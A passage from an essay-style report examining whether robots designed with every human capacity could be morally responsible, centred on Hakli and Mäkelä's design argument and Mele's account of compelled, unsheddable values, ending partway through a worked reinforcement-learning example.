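# Whether designed robots can be morally responsible

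## Moral responsibility, autonomy and design

A person is morally responsible for something they did when praise or blame for it would be fitting. Ordinary adults are responsible for most of what they do. Infants and dogs are not, and few people think that any present-day robot is. Philosophers usually explain why robots are not responsible by naming something they lack, such as consciousness, feelings or a grasp of right and wrong. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) instead argues that even a robot with every capacity of a responsible human would not be responsible, because other agents designed the character it acts from. This claim is known as the design argument, and most of the words in it also have looser everyday uses that can cause confusion.

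"Robot" is the easiest of these terms to define. ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a programmed machine with moving parts and some degree of autonomy, which travels, handles things or positions them. The definition includes the robot's control system. Factory arms and warehouse carts fit this definition. So do the robots in the philosophical debate, though Hakli and Mäkelä have in mind "the most sophisticated robot imaginable".

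### What "responsible" means

If a care robot in a nursing home breaks a patient's arm by gripping it too hard while lifting her out of bed, the question "Who is responsible?" could mean several things.

People who ask whether a robot is responsible for an injury may be asking about causes. If a robot's gripper breaks someone's arm, the robot is causally responsible, much as a falling branch would be. But little follows from this about whether the robot is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may well not be blameworthy for it. Young children can also cause harm before they have the powers that would make them candidates for blame.

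People who ask about a robot's responsibility could be asking about legal liability, meaning who must pay or face a penalty. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, cites a 1983 US case in which a jury awarded $10 million over a killing by a robot. A court can make such an award without deciding whether the robot deserves blame. Under strict liability, a producer pays for harm whether or not it was at fault, so the court does not need a blameworthy human either. AI Futures' *AI and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of lifts, which once had human operators who answered for accidents. When lifts began to run by themselves, no one had to treat them as responsible agents, because liability passed to the manufacturer for faulty design, the building's owner for poor maintenance, or the passenger for misuse.

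"Responsibility" can also mean a duty. A nurse may be responsible for checking the robot's grip setting every morning. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives another example, in which a car maker is responsible for the car's technical safety, the driver for the driving and the mechanic for the maintenance. These duties exist before anything goes wrong. A nurse who skipped the check may deserve some blame afterwards, but a person can have a duty without deserving any blame.

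Moral responsibility is a separate matter from all of these. It concerns whether anyone deserves blame for the broken arm, and whether the robot could be the one who does. Deserving blame is also different from receiving it. The patient may curse the robot, but this doesn't show that the robot is responsible, just as shouting at a printer doesn't show that the printer is. Acting on purpose is not enough for moral responsibility either. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear is conscious, responds to its surroundings and acts purposefully, yet it is not a fit target of moral blame.

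### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and the two together sufficient, according to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia. The control condition is about whether the person acted freely. The knowledge condition is about whether she was aware of what she was doing, including its consequences and its moral significance. In the entry's running example, John presses a button on a wall that starts a treadmill, and Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. The excuse weakens if his ignorance was his own fault, say because he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button.

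The care robot could likewise have lacked the relevant knowledge, perhaps because a faulty sensor led it to register the patient's arm as a bed rail. But a far more capable robot might recognise the arm, foresee the fracture, understand that hurting her was wrong and grip anyway, because it cared more about finishing its round on time. That robot would have the relevant knowledge, but its control would still be in dispute. Somebody else made it care so much about punctuality, so it is unclear whether it governed its own act in the way that responsibility requires.

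Gudmunsen (2023) identifies the same point of dispute in *Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on whether anyone can design a moral agent. On Gudmunsen's account, an agent with too little autonomy lacks the relevant control over what it does. This control requires more than the power to move one's limbs, since sleepwalkers and people acting under a compulsion can move but ordinarily escape blame. Some philosophers describe the condition as free will, others as autonomy, and others as the ability to recognise reasons and act on them.

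### Two senses of autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law. In philosophy, a person is autonomous when she governs herself by values that are her own. Hakli and Mäkelä quote the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, who describes autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and preferences and then either identify with them or change them. Formosa and colleagues sort the requirements in present-day theories into two groups. Competency conditions concern skills and attitudes. The agent must be able to examine her values and adopt goals after reflection, and she must trust and respect herself. Authenticity conditions require that her values be her own and not the product of manipulation, oppression or undue influence. A person can have the skills but lack authentic values. For example, someone who grew up in a cult might be a sharp and reflective thinker but always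 reason from the leader's premises.

Engineers use the word "autonomy" differently, and their use has spread into everyday talk of autonomous vehicles and drones. ISO defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on the machine's current state and what it senses, without human intervention. Someone other than the machine intends those tasks. Writers on software agents mean much the same thing by autonomy. For example, *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) adopts a definition on which an autonomous system needs little or no human intervention once it is in use.

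Machines differ in what may be called engineering autonomy. Formosa and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that finds its own route has some of it, while a remote-controlled car has none. But the self-driving car does not choose its destination, and it has no general ability to choose its goals or the rules it follows. Gudmunsen infers that it cannot be responsible, and adds that nobody expects it to be. A care robot that works alone on a ward all night has a good deal of engineering autonomy, but it could have that without holding any values.

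Yamada (2025), in *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, treats the two senses of autonomy as ends of one scale. Yamada defines weak autonomy as choosing the means to goals that come from outside, and strong autonomy as setting one's own goals and values and revising them when necessary. On this account, a machine becomes strongly autonomous by acquiring a function that rebuilds its own standards of evaluation. This is a reasonable account of what competency would require in a machine, but it does not settle the question of authenticity, because a robot could revise its goals very freely and still do so by a standard that its makers had installed. Defenders and critics of the design argument disagree about whether that would matter.

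### Determinism

Determinism is the thesis that past events and the laws of nature together fix every later event, including human choices. Incompatibilists hold that if this is true, nobody is free or responsible. According to their Consequence Argument, determinism would make a person's acts consequences of the remote past and the laws of nature, and since neither of those is up to her, her acts would not be up to her either. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. An argument that goes back to Hobbes and Hume distinguishes causing from forcing, since a person whose choice has causes may still do exactly what she chooses, unlike someone in chains. Critics answer that people whose desires come from brainwashing or indoctrination also do what they choose, yet their responsibility is doubtful. Many compatibilists therefore require more than acting as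 one chooses, and some add a condition about the agent's past. Compatibilism is the majority view among professional philosophers, almost 60% of whom described themselves as compatibilists in a survey cited by List (2025) in *Can AI systems have free will?*.

Hakli and Mäkelä's objection to robot responsibility concerns the kind of determination that a robot undergoes. They explicitly distinguish this objection from the quick argument that robots run on programs, so they are not free, and therefore not responsible. They accept that genes, upbringing and surroundings may determine a human's character too.

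List's view gives another reason to distrust the quick argument. List holds that a system has free will if the best explanation of its behavior treats it as an agent with goals, alternatives to choose from, and control over its actions through its own beliefs and aims. Deterministic code does not rule this out. A complete description of the machine's circuits may leave only one possible next step, while a coarser description, in terms of its beliefs and goals, leaves several open, and List thinks the coarser description is the one that matters for choice. List also rejects the requirement that a free agent control everything that shaped its personality, since no human could meet it. Free will in List's sense is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, because a responsible agent must also be capable of moral thought.

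A compatibilist who accepts the design argument must explain why design removes responsibility when the ordinary causes that shape everyone's character do not.

### What counts as design

Gudmunsen defines design as intentionally making or altering a physical material so that the resulting thing has a function. Fixing a rough sponge to the end of a stick to scratch one's back is design, but just picking up a stick to do so is not, though some philosophers of technology would count choosing the stick as enough. The function can be broad, as when someone designs a material simply to be strong, and the design can fail, as with a bridge that cannot carry its load. Software counts because it exists physically in the hardware that runs it. Machine-learning systems also count, however complex or independent they become, because people still shape the material to serve a purpose. Even a robot that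 matched a human being in every function would be a designed thing whose function was, roughly, to match a human being.

People also talk of design in nature, as when they say that the frog's tongue is long for catching flies or that the heart is there to pump blood. This is "teleological" design, which means only that one can explain the thing by what it is for. Intentional design also requires that an agent gave the thing its function. Evolution has no intentions and performs no actions, so it designs in the teleological sense at most. The design argument has to be about intentional design, because human organs have functions too and humans are still responsible. These definitions cannot settle whether it *should* make a moral difference that an agent fixed a being's character, when a blind process might have fixed the same one.

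Whether an agent counts as designed also depends on how much the designer fixes. Gudmunsen imagines altering one gene in a human zygote to make the eventual person more resistant to cancer. The alteration is intentional and physical, but it explains hardly anything the person goes on to do, and Gudmunsen does not count her as designed. Dogs, which have long been selectively bred, are a borderline case. The restriction is partly a stipulation, but without it the claim that no designed agent can be responsible would be false, because the cancer-resistant woman plainly can be. The interesting cases are those in which the designer shapes the agent's character.

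### Three ways to be human-like

A robot can be human-like in its looks, with a face, skin and two hands. It can also be human-like in its behaviour, by which Yamada means that people can interact with it as they would with one another, without knowing or needing to know whether it thinks or feels. Or it can have human capacities, so that it really believes, feels and reflects. These kinds of likeness can occur separately. A lifelike mannequin that plays recorded greetings looks human but does almost nothing. A program that converses by text may behave like a person without having a body. Philosophers also discuss "zombies", hypothetical beings that behave just as people do but experience nothing.

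Hakli and Mäkelä list the capacities that people commonly ascribe to a normal adult under six headings: intentionality (having beliefs, desires and intentions, including ones about one's own mental states), rationality and action, sentience, autonomy, normative understanding, and sociality and personhood. The list includes planning, empathy, moral reasoning and even weakness of will. They do not claim that every item is necessary for moral agency, or that the whole list is sufficient. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that engineers build all these capacities into a robot, as they also do in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They have no need to deny that the robot has a human face or behaves like a human, so the robot in the design argument can be human-like in its looks, behaviour and capacities. How people judge such robots is a separate, empirical question.

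"Autonomy" can mean either the capacity to govern oneself or the actual condition of self-government, a distinction that Hakli and Mäkelä take from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. They can therefore concede that a robot has the capacity, since it sets goals, controls itself and reflects critically on its values, and still deny that it governs itself, because the values it would govern itself by came from its engineers.

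## The argument that design rules out responsibility

Hakli and Mäkelä think that naming a capacity robots lack is generally a good way to argue that robots are not responsible. But engineers can easily answer that argument, so the design argument starts instead from how robots got their capacities.

### Naming a missing capacity

John Searle argued in 1980 that a computer which only manipulates symbols by formal rules does not understand what the symbols mean. Later writers extended this argument to deny that robots can be responsible. Daniel Dennett was more willing to credit machines with beliefs and desires, but held that a responsible agent also needs attitudes about its own attitudes, such as a wish to be less greedy. He saw little sign of these in the robots of the 1990s. Raffaele Rodogno argues that an agent cannot grasp morality unless it has feelings and understands when they are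 appropriate. Robert Sparrow thinks people can hold an agent responsible only if it makes sense to reward or punish it, which is doubtful for a robot that cannot suffer.

Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, names free choice as one of two capacities that moral agency requires. An agent chooses freely only if it is at least the direct cause of its own behaviour. If someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry, he does not freely choose what he then does. The case resembles design because another person produced the state that causes his behaviour. But the drugged man, unlike the robot in the design argument, has also lost his self-control.

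Engineers can answer such arguments by promising to build the missing capacity into the next generation of robots. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, roboticists have said they can implement virtually every capacity on the usual lists. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* gives this kind of answer about guilt. Human guilt works partly as error correction, because criticism from others leads a guilty person to revise how they represent the situation in which they chose wrongly. Robots that are useful in society would need something with the same function, which the essay calls machine guilt. A critic may object that machine guilt is not real guilt because it doesn't hurt, but engineers can then offer to build the capacity to feel that pain as well.

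Such an offer doesn't prove that anyone can build the thing, but showing that robots *cannot* be responsible takes more than a list of what present robots lack.

At the end of their 2016 paper, Hakli and Mäkelä suggest that robots might instead lack weaknesses. Morality matters to people partly because they feel urges to act against their better judgement and have to struggle to do right. Robots may be too tireless and consistent to be moral in the full sense. But an engineer could deal with that too by building a robot that gives in to temptation, though Hakli and Mäkelä remark that it may be in nobody's interest to have one.

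According to this argument, a robot might have every capacity its engineers set out to give it, including the ability to adopt the values it judges best supported by reasons, and still not be morally responsible, because it also matters how the robot acquired those capacities.

### Earlier arguments from programming

Other philosophers had already appealed to the fact that people program robots. In 2008 Selmer Bringsjord described a laboratory robot named PERI that could either hold on to a ball representing the Earth or drop it. Holding the ball stood for a moral action and dropping it for an immoral one. According to Simon's (2020) summary in *A Lack Intentionality of and Free Will in Robots*, PERI does one or the other only because of its coding. Bringsjord concluded that people should fear what other people may do with robots, not the robots themselves. That is sensible advice about PERI,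 but PERI lacks nearly every capacity of a responsible adult, so the example cannot show whether coding would still rule out responsibility in a robot that had them all.

A fuller argument came in 2006 from Johnson, in *Computer systems*. Johnson gives five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action open to moral evaluation:

1. There is an agent with internal mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
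2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal states cause this outward event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone who can be harmed or helped.

Computer systems can meet all of these conditions except the one about mental states. Johnson denies that they have mental states, and adds that even if they did, they would have no intending to act, because an intending to act arises from an agent's freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack does not. On Johnson's account, John formed an intending to act and Jack did not, and this difference is connected to their freedom.

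Johnson also considers machines that learn. A program might search the internet for vulnerable computers, plant a worm in each, and improve its methods until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it works. But the program still "learns as it was programmed to learn", and Johnson concludes that designer, program and user act together.

Part of this argument is that designed robots cannot intend freely. Engineers might try to give them this capacity by building a machine whose behaviour is not deterministic. Johnson replies that nobody could know whether such a machine was non-deterministic in the way that humans are. Compatibilists would deny that responsibility requires non-determinism.

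Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, imagine an agent controlled by a table. If the agent cannot modify the table, they argue, it is not a moral agent, and its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. A user who sees only the behaviour may miss this, but the designer can see it. If the agent can modify the whole table, and can learn and form something like intentions, they argue that the designer still has "strong moral responsibility". This may well be true, but it doesn't show that the agent has no responsibility of its own, since responsibility can be shared, as when two people are both to blame for a burglary.

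The philosopher Susan Wolf came closer to Hakli and Mäkelä's argument with an imaginary robot that makes choices. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes her verdict that the robot chooses its actions "only because he is programmed to so choose". Wolf concludes that purely rational people would not feel towards it the emotions, such as resentment and gratitude, by which they hold one another responsible, though they might have other feelings about it. She denies that the robot is responsible even though she grants that it makes choices. Her verdict depends heavily on the word "programmed", so a defender has to explain why being programmed to choose in a certain way rules out responsibility. Hakli and Mäkelä take their explanation from the philosopher Alfred Mele.

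### Ann and Beth

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele defends a historical view of autonomy and responsibility. On this view, two agents can be psychologically identical now while only one is autonomous, because they acquired their values differently. Hakli and Mäkelä quote one of Mele's examples at length.

Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has refined her reasons for this through years of careful reflection, and she is confident that working such long days would destroy the breadth and richness of her life. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and then brainwashers to give Beth the same hierarchy of values and remove every competing value. Neither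 woman knows about this. Beth becomes an industrious philosopher who loves her work. When she reflects critically on her priorities, she fully endorses them, just as Ann endorses hers.

Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, their present capacities cannot explain the difference, because Beth would pass any test of those capacities that Ann passes. Beth would identify with her desires and keep them after careful thought, but she would be judging her new values by standards that the brainwashers also gave her.

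Hakli and Mäkelä infer that robots are in Beth's position. Engineering a robot's character, they write, is closer to this kind of manipulation than to the way real moral agents acquire theirs. So far this is only an analogy, and the cases clearly differ. Beth had a life and values of her own, which the dean took from her, but a new robot has none to lose. Readers may well agree with Mele because they pity Beth for that loss.

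Mele's later work gives some support to this suspicion. In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), Mele writes that the most powerful cases against non-historical views involve agents who were responsible for having long-standing values and then received radically different ones. An example is an exceptionally nice person who worked hard to become nice and wakes up one morning with the values of a ruthless killer. A newly built robot has no earlier values to lose. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore need a reason to think that installed values can undermine autonomy even when they replace nothing.

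### Compelled attitudes and the devil's creature

They find this reason in Mele's account of compulsion. Mele uses "pro-attitude" for any state that moves an agent towards something, such as a desire, value, preference or goal. A pro-attitude is practically unsheddable if the agent cannot get rid of it or greatly weaken it, and her psychological constitution prevents her from voluntarily bringing about conditions that would give her the power to do so. A man who cannot simply decide to stop fearing dogs, but who could sign up for therapy that would cure him, therefore has a fear that he can shed.

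Mele then states that an agent authentically has a pro-attitude over a period only if the agent's having it over that period is not "compelled*". The asterisk marks compulsion that the agent did not arrange. Someone who pays a hypnotist to give her a permanent disgust for cigarettes cannot shed that disgust, but it may still be authentically hers because she arranged it. From here on, this report uses "compelled" in Mele's sense, without the asterisk.

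This definition does not require the agent to have had earlier values. Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable pro-attitudes. The agent identifies with these attitudes, and the devil has also given it reasons to do so. The agent had no powers of control over its own mind when the devil produced the attitudes, so the devil did not bypass such powers in the way the brainwashers bypassed Beth's. Mele still considers the attitudes compelled and calls them compelled innate pro-attitudes. Mele extends the idea to an existing agent when someone engineers its pro-attitudes before it has any control over its mental life.

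This extension suits robots well, because engineers may assemble a robot, switch it on and set its goals before it can reflect on anything. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, such a robot is in the same position as the devil's creature. The devil's creature is therefore a better model for the design argument than Beth.

A comparison with Athena, another of Mele's imaginary agents, shows what is wrong with the devil's creature. Athena comes into existence by magic, complete with beliefs, desires and values, but she has a robust ability to shed each of her pro-attitudes. Mele sees nothing to stop her from having them autonomously, other things being equal. (He does not claim that Athena is possible. On some theories of the mind, a being with no past would have no thoughts at all.) Neither Athena nor the devil's creature chose its first values, but only Athena can shed hers. So on Mele's theory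 a ready-made character is not enough to rule out autonomy, and Hakli and Mäkelä need to show that there is some part of its character that the robot can't shed.

### The premises

Hakli and Mäkelä do not number their premises, but their argument can be set out like this:

1. An agent is morally responsible for an action only if it performs the action autonomously.
2. An agent does not act autonomously when it acts from a compelled pro-attitude, which is one that it cannot shed and whose hold on it the agent did not arrange.
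3. Every robot acts from some goal that its makers installed and that it cannot shed.
4. No robot arranged for this goal to have its hold.
5. Therefore, no robot is morally responsible for what it does.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Consider the care robot that broke a patient's arm because it cared more about finishing its round on time. Suppose its engineers gave it one basic goal, a high score from the ward's scheduling system, and it came to care about punctuality because punctual rounds scored well. It might stop caring about punctuality if the scoring changed. But suppose it could never give up the goal of scoring well and never arranged to have that goal. Then the goal is compelled. Since the robot's haste came from a compelled goal, the robot did not break the arm autonomously, and it is not to blame.

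**Responsibility requires autonomy.** Few philosophers would reject this premise, though Gudmunsen notes that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call the requirement "guidance control". But some who accept it may mean different things by "autonomy". After the brainwashing, Beth controls her working day as well as Ann controls hers. Someone might accept that responsibility requires this sort of control but deny that it requires authentic values. The argument works only if "autonomously" means the same thing here as in the premise about compelled attitudes.

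Autonomy must also mean more than independence from an operator. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, argues that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it meets three requirements. It must be significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, people must be unable to explain its behaviour without ascribing to it some intention to do good or harm, and it must behave in a way that shows an understanding of responsibility. The care robot could meet all three while acting from a goal it cannot give up. Hakli and Mäkelä would say that its independence came too late, because its programmers had already settled how it would use it.

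Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a responsible agent must be autonomous "at least in some measure". This qualification makes their task harder. If a modest degree of autonomy is enough, they have to show that a compelled goal leaves the robot with less than that, not just with less autonomy than a human has.

**Acting from a compelled attitude is not autonomous.** Defenders of this premise have to reject the non-historical view, on which only an agent's present make-up matters. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that if a person wholeheartedly endorses a desire, and it fits with the rest of their attitudes, how they got it makes no difference to their responsibility.

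Mele's condition concerns whether an attitude is authentically one's own, so Hakli and Mäkelä also have to extend it to actions. They say that responsibility is undermined for actions "rooted in" compelled attitudes, but an action can be rooted in an attitude in more than one way. A woman may have taken up the violin to please her parents and now play because she loves the music. Her wish to please them explains how she came to play, but it is no longer her reason for playing. Similarly, the care robot might have begun to treat patients gently for the sake of its score and later come to value their comfort for its own sake. If an action is rooted in whatever originally led the agent to it, then everything the robot does is rooted in its installed goal. If it is rooted only in the agent's present reasons, the argument might not apply to some of the robot's kind acts.

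Mele's own position gives this premise only partial support. The condition that Mele now defends covers people whose values changed suddenly. An agent is not responsible for an action if

- for years his values ruled out his even wanting to do such a thing,
- he was responsible for having those values,
- recent manipulation, to which he did not consent, radically transformed them so that the action became attractive, and
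- either he could not bring himself to do anything else, or only the implanted values gave him any ability to do so.

A new robot has no earlier values, so this condition does not apply to it. Mele also denies that implanted values always remove responsibility.

Mele's caution is clearest in the case of "minutelings". Scientists grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it the complete psychological profile of a real adult, including false memories. The resulting being lives for a minute at most, and Mele is agnostic about whether it is responsible for a morally significant decision it makes in that time. A minuteling is about as thoroughly manufactured as an agent could be, so Hakli and Mäkelä cannot simply cite Mele against manufactured agents. They rely on the 1995 account of compulsion, and on a further inference from compelled attitudes to the loss of responsibility.

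**Every robot has an installed goal that it cannot get rid of.** Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot with no objective would have no motivation to act, or even to learn, so its makers must give it at least one, such as a reward function. In reinforcement learning, this is the rule that scores the results of the robot's behaviour, and the robot adjusts its behaviour to increase the score. Hakli and Mäkelä count the reward function as a pro-attitude by adopting Dennett's "intentional stance", which means explaining and predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. A critic could reply that the reward function might shape what the robot wants without being one of the things it wants, just as people often acquire tastes through pleasure without having pleasure as their goal.

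Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), makes a similar claim without using Mele's theory. Popa accepts that AI systems may set goals of their own, but argues that these are sub-goals that serve their designers' higher-level goals. For example, when a program that monitors a user's mental health receives ambiguous information, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm and advise the user to seek help. The program makes this decision itself, but the decision makes sense only given the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help. Popa extends the point to artificial life forms that could reproduce. Animals have their own goals of survival and reproduction, whereas the artificial creatures would reproduce because this suited somebody's research project.

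Popa also concludes that AI systems cannot be morally responsible. But Popa's argument depends on whose purposes a system serves, while Hakli and Mäkelä's also requires that the robot cannot give up the goal. They say that installed objectives "seem to be practically unsheddable", and they contrast robots with an imaginary mercenary who takes on the values of his father, a tyrannical soldier, and kills for a living. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable, reflects on his aims, goes through an identity crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether anyone can even imagine this story about a robot, one that thinks, for example, that it used to work in a factory but got bored and now does maths.

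This doubt is in some tension with Hakli and Mäkelä's earlier supposition that the robot reflects critically on its values and adopts the ones it judges best supported by reasons. A robot that can do this has at least some of the mercenary's powers. They can answer that it uses these powers to serve an objective it cannot revise, and they deny that learning would free it from that objective. But the premise is that *every* robot has such an objective. A single robot that could shed any of its attitudes, as Athena can, would be a counterexample, even if its makers had designed every detail of it.

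The premise that the robot did not arrange its goals is the easiest to defend, since a robot cannot have arranged the goals it had before it could arrange anything. It might later ask an engineer to lock one of its values in place, and it would then have arranged that value's hold on it. But some earlier motive would have led it to ask, and if that motive was compelled, the problem remains. So the premise is secure as long as it concerns the robot's original goal. It may also hold for a human infant, for much the same reason, which is why critics of the argument press the comparison with humans.

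### How strong the conclusion is

Hakli and Mäkelä sometimes claim less than the numbered argument concludes. In their 2016 paper, they say that having all the capacities "may not be enough" for responsibility, and they describe their aim as diagnostic. Most people have a firm intuition that robots are not moral agents. Hakli and Mäkelä think intuitions carry little weight as evidence, and they want to find out what might justify this one. But in the same paper they say flatly that robots cannot be morally responsible.

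*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, the 2019 version in *The Monist*, is firmer throughout. It opens with the practical worry that people who hand decisions to learning machines give up both control over those decisions and knowledge of what they will be, so nobody may seem responsible for the results. Some writers have proposed holding the machines responsible instead. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that robots, as products of engineering, cannot have the autonomy that moral responsibility requires. They add that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partially responsible either, even as parts of "hybrid agents" made up of people and machines. In the abstract of a talk based on this paper, Hakli distinguishes two meanings of the question whether AI can be responsible, and argues that AI research can be responsible but AI agents cannot.

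The 2019 paper is explicitly about what is conceptually possible, not only about present-day robots. The earlier paper suggested that robots get their characters through manipulation "by practical necessity". Practical necessity might be enough to show that no robot anyone is likely to build will be responsible. But to show that no robot *could* be responsible, Hakli and Mäkelä would have to rule out a robot with Athena's powers. The observation that a robot needs some goal to get started doesn't rule one out, because the robot might be able to shed that goal later.

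### Compulsion without a designer

Hakli and Mäkelä add that their argument does not depend on other intentional agents having programmed the robot. Mele's definition of compulsion concerns the agent's inability to shed an attitude it did not arrange to have, whatever its source. If lightning struck a heap of spare parts and produced a robot with an unsheddable love of order, that love would be compelled too.

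This allows them to include robots that nobody designed in detail. Their imagined robot might even have been produced by artificial evolution, in which case an engineer may not have picked its particular values. But it also means that design matters less to the argument than their own summary suggests. The conclusion would still follow if the third premise didn't mention the robot's makers.

Gudmunsen instead states the view as a "Design Hypothesis", according to which the act of design *always* makes an agent fail the conditions for autonomy. This differs from the claim about compulsion. If an engineer builds a robot that can shed every one of its values, the Design Hypothesis implies that the robot is not autonomous, even though its values are not compelled in Mele's sense. The robot that lightning made has a compelled love of order, although nobody designed it. A critic who shows that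 some designed agents could be autonomous therefore refutes the Design Hypothesis, but not necessarily the argument from compulsion. Someone who relies on compulsion alone cannot answer the comparison with humans just by pointing out that evolution is not an agent.

The story of Ann and Beth also helps explain how Hakli and Mäkelä can object to a robot's history without objecting to determinism itself. Mele can count Ann as autonomous even if earlier events fixed all her values, and Beth would lack autonomy whether or not determinism is true, because of what the brainwashers did to her. A robot with strictly deterministic circuits might likewise be able to shed its goals, if it would give them up on finding good reasons to. If a robot could never give up its goals, adding randomness to its circuits would not help.

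## What "fixed" means: values an agent cannot shed

Hakli and Mäkelä's argument depends on the claim that every robot has some goal it cannot get rid of. People might call a goal "fixed" because it never changes, because nobody can change it, or because the agent who has it cannot change it. Only the third sense matters to the argument, and evidence about the other two can easily mislead.

An agent can keep a value for life and still be able to shed it. A woman who is as honest at eighty as she was at twenty may have often questioned whether honesty was worth the trouble and found good reasons for it each time. If she had found better reasons against it, she would have become less honest. A care robot that is gentle with patients for its whole working life might be like her, so its record would not show that its gentleness was compelled.

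A value can also change even though its owner has no power to change it. If engineers send the robot a software update that replaces its love of punctuality with a love of thoroughness, its character changes through no action of its own. The fact that people can easily reprogram robots is therefore no evidence that robots can shed their goals.

*Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) quotes Mele's full definition of "unsheddable", under which an agent is stuck with a value only if he cannot give himself the power to shed it and will not gain that power in some other way. Suppose engineers will install a module on Friday that lets a robot inspect and rewrite its own goals, and the robot can do nothing to bring this about. Its goals are still not unsheddable over the month as a whole, because it will gain the power to shed them. An update that only swapped one goal for another would not give it that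 power. Because the definition applies to periods of time, a robot might be stuck with a goal in its first year and able to drop it in its second.

One of Mele's examples, which Weimer also discusses, shows why being unable to shed an attitude might matter. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience addiction directly. Later she concludes that the experiment is too dangerous and judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin at once, but she can't. Mele concludes that she does not govern herself in keeping the desire, even though she acquired it on purpose. Weimer concludes that autonomy requires continuing control over one's attitudes as well as the right sort of origin. Alice's desire is not compelled in Mele's technical sense, because she arranged it. So an attitude that a person cannot shed can reduce their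 autonomy somewhat even when nobody else helped produce it.

### Athena and an engineer's copy of her

Athena, who comes into existence by magic with her beliefs and values in place, is the opposite case because she can shed any of her attitudes. Mele compares this to the ordinary ability not to act on a resistible desire, such as the desire for a second slice of cake. If she can shed a value instantly, she may hold her values autonomously from the first moment, and she could then be responsible for something she does in that moment. If she needed a month of reflection to drop a value, she would have a weaker claim to hold autonomously the values she acts on in her first minute.

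Suppose an engineer studies Athena and builds a robot with exactly her psychology, including the power to shed values. The table compares Athena and this robot with the devil's creature and the robot that lightning made from spare parts.

| Agent | Origin | Can it shed all of its attitudes? | Does it have compelled attitudes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athena | Magic | Yes | No |
| The engineer's copy of Athena | Design | Yes | No |
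| The devil's creature | Design | No | Yes |
| The robot made by lightning | Chance | No | Yes |

The answers in the last column depend on whether the agent can shed its values, regardless of where those values came from. If compulsion is what rules out responsibility, the argument rests on the values being fixed rather than designed. Someone who still feels that the engineer's copy is less responsible than Athena needs a different argument, one that shows why having a designer matters morally.

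Design could still be evidence that a robot cannot shed its goals. A company that sells care robots wants to be sure they will go on caring for patients, so it has a reason to make that goal as hard to lose as possible, whereas nobody had such a reason in Athena's case. Commercial robots are therefore likely to have goals they cannot shed, but *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* makes a claim about every possible robot, including the copy of Athena.

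Athena can shed *each* of her attitudes, but it does not follow that she can sensibly shed them all together. To decide that a value is not worth keeping, she has to care about something else, and at the start she cares only about what she was created to care about.

### Does a robot need an installed goal?

Hakli and Mäkelä defended the premise by arguing that a robot without an objective would neither act nor learn. But even if a robot always needs some goal, it may not always need the same one. It might start with one goal, acquire a second, and then drop the first.

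It is also doubtful that a reward function is one of the robot's goals. Papers on reinforcement learning, such as *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents*, usually describe agents as acting to maximise a reward signal. This could mean that the agent wants reward, or only that training strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. An invented example shows how much the two can differ.

A robot is learning to carry water to patients. Its engineers give it a reward of 1 when it visits a thirsty patient and 0 when it visits anyone else. The robot has two signals from each bed. It sees clearly whether the call lamp is lit, so the lamp signal is 1 or 0. Its camera picks up signs of thirst only faintly, so the thirst signal is 0.5 or 0. It rates each bed like this:

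rating = (*a* × lamp signal) + (*b* × thirst signal)

The weights *a* and *b* both start at 0, so at first the robot has no preference between beds and picks them at random. After each visit the training program adjusts each weight by this rule:

new weight = old weight + 0.6 × (reward − rating) × signal

During training, every thirsty patient has a lit lamp and no other patient does. On the first visit to a thirsty patient, the rating is 0 and the reward is 1, so *a* rises to 0.6 and *b* to 0.3. The rating for that bed is now 0.6 + (0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75. Further visits bring *a* close to 0.8 and *b* close to 0.4, where the rating matches the reward, since 0.8 + (0.4 × 0.5) = 1.

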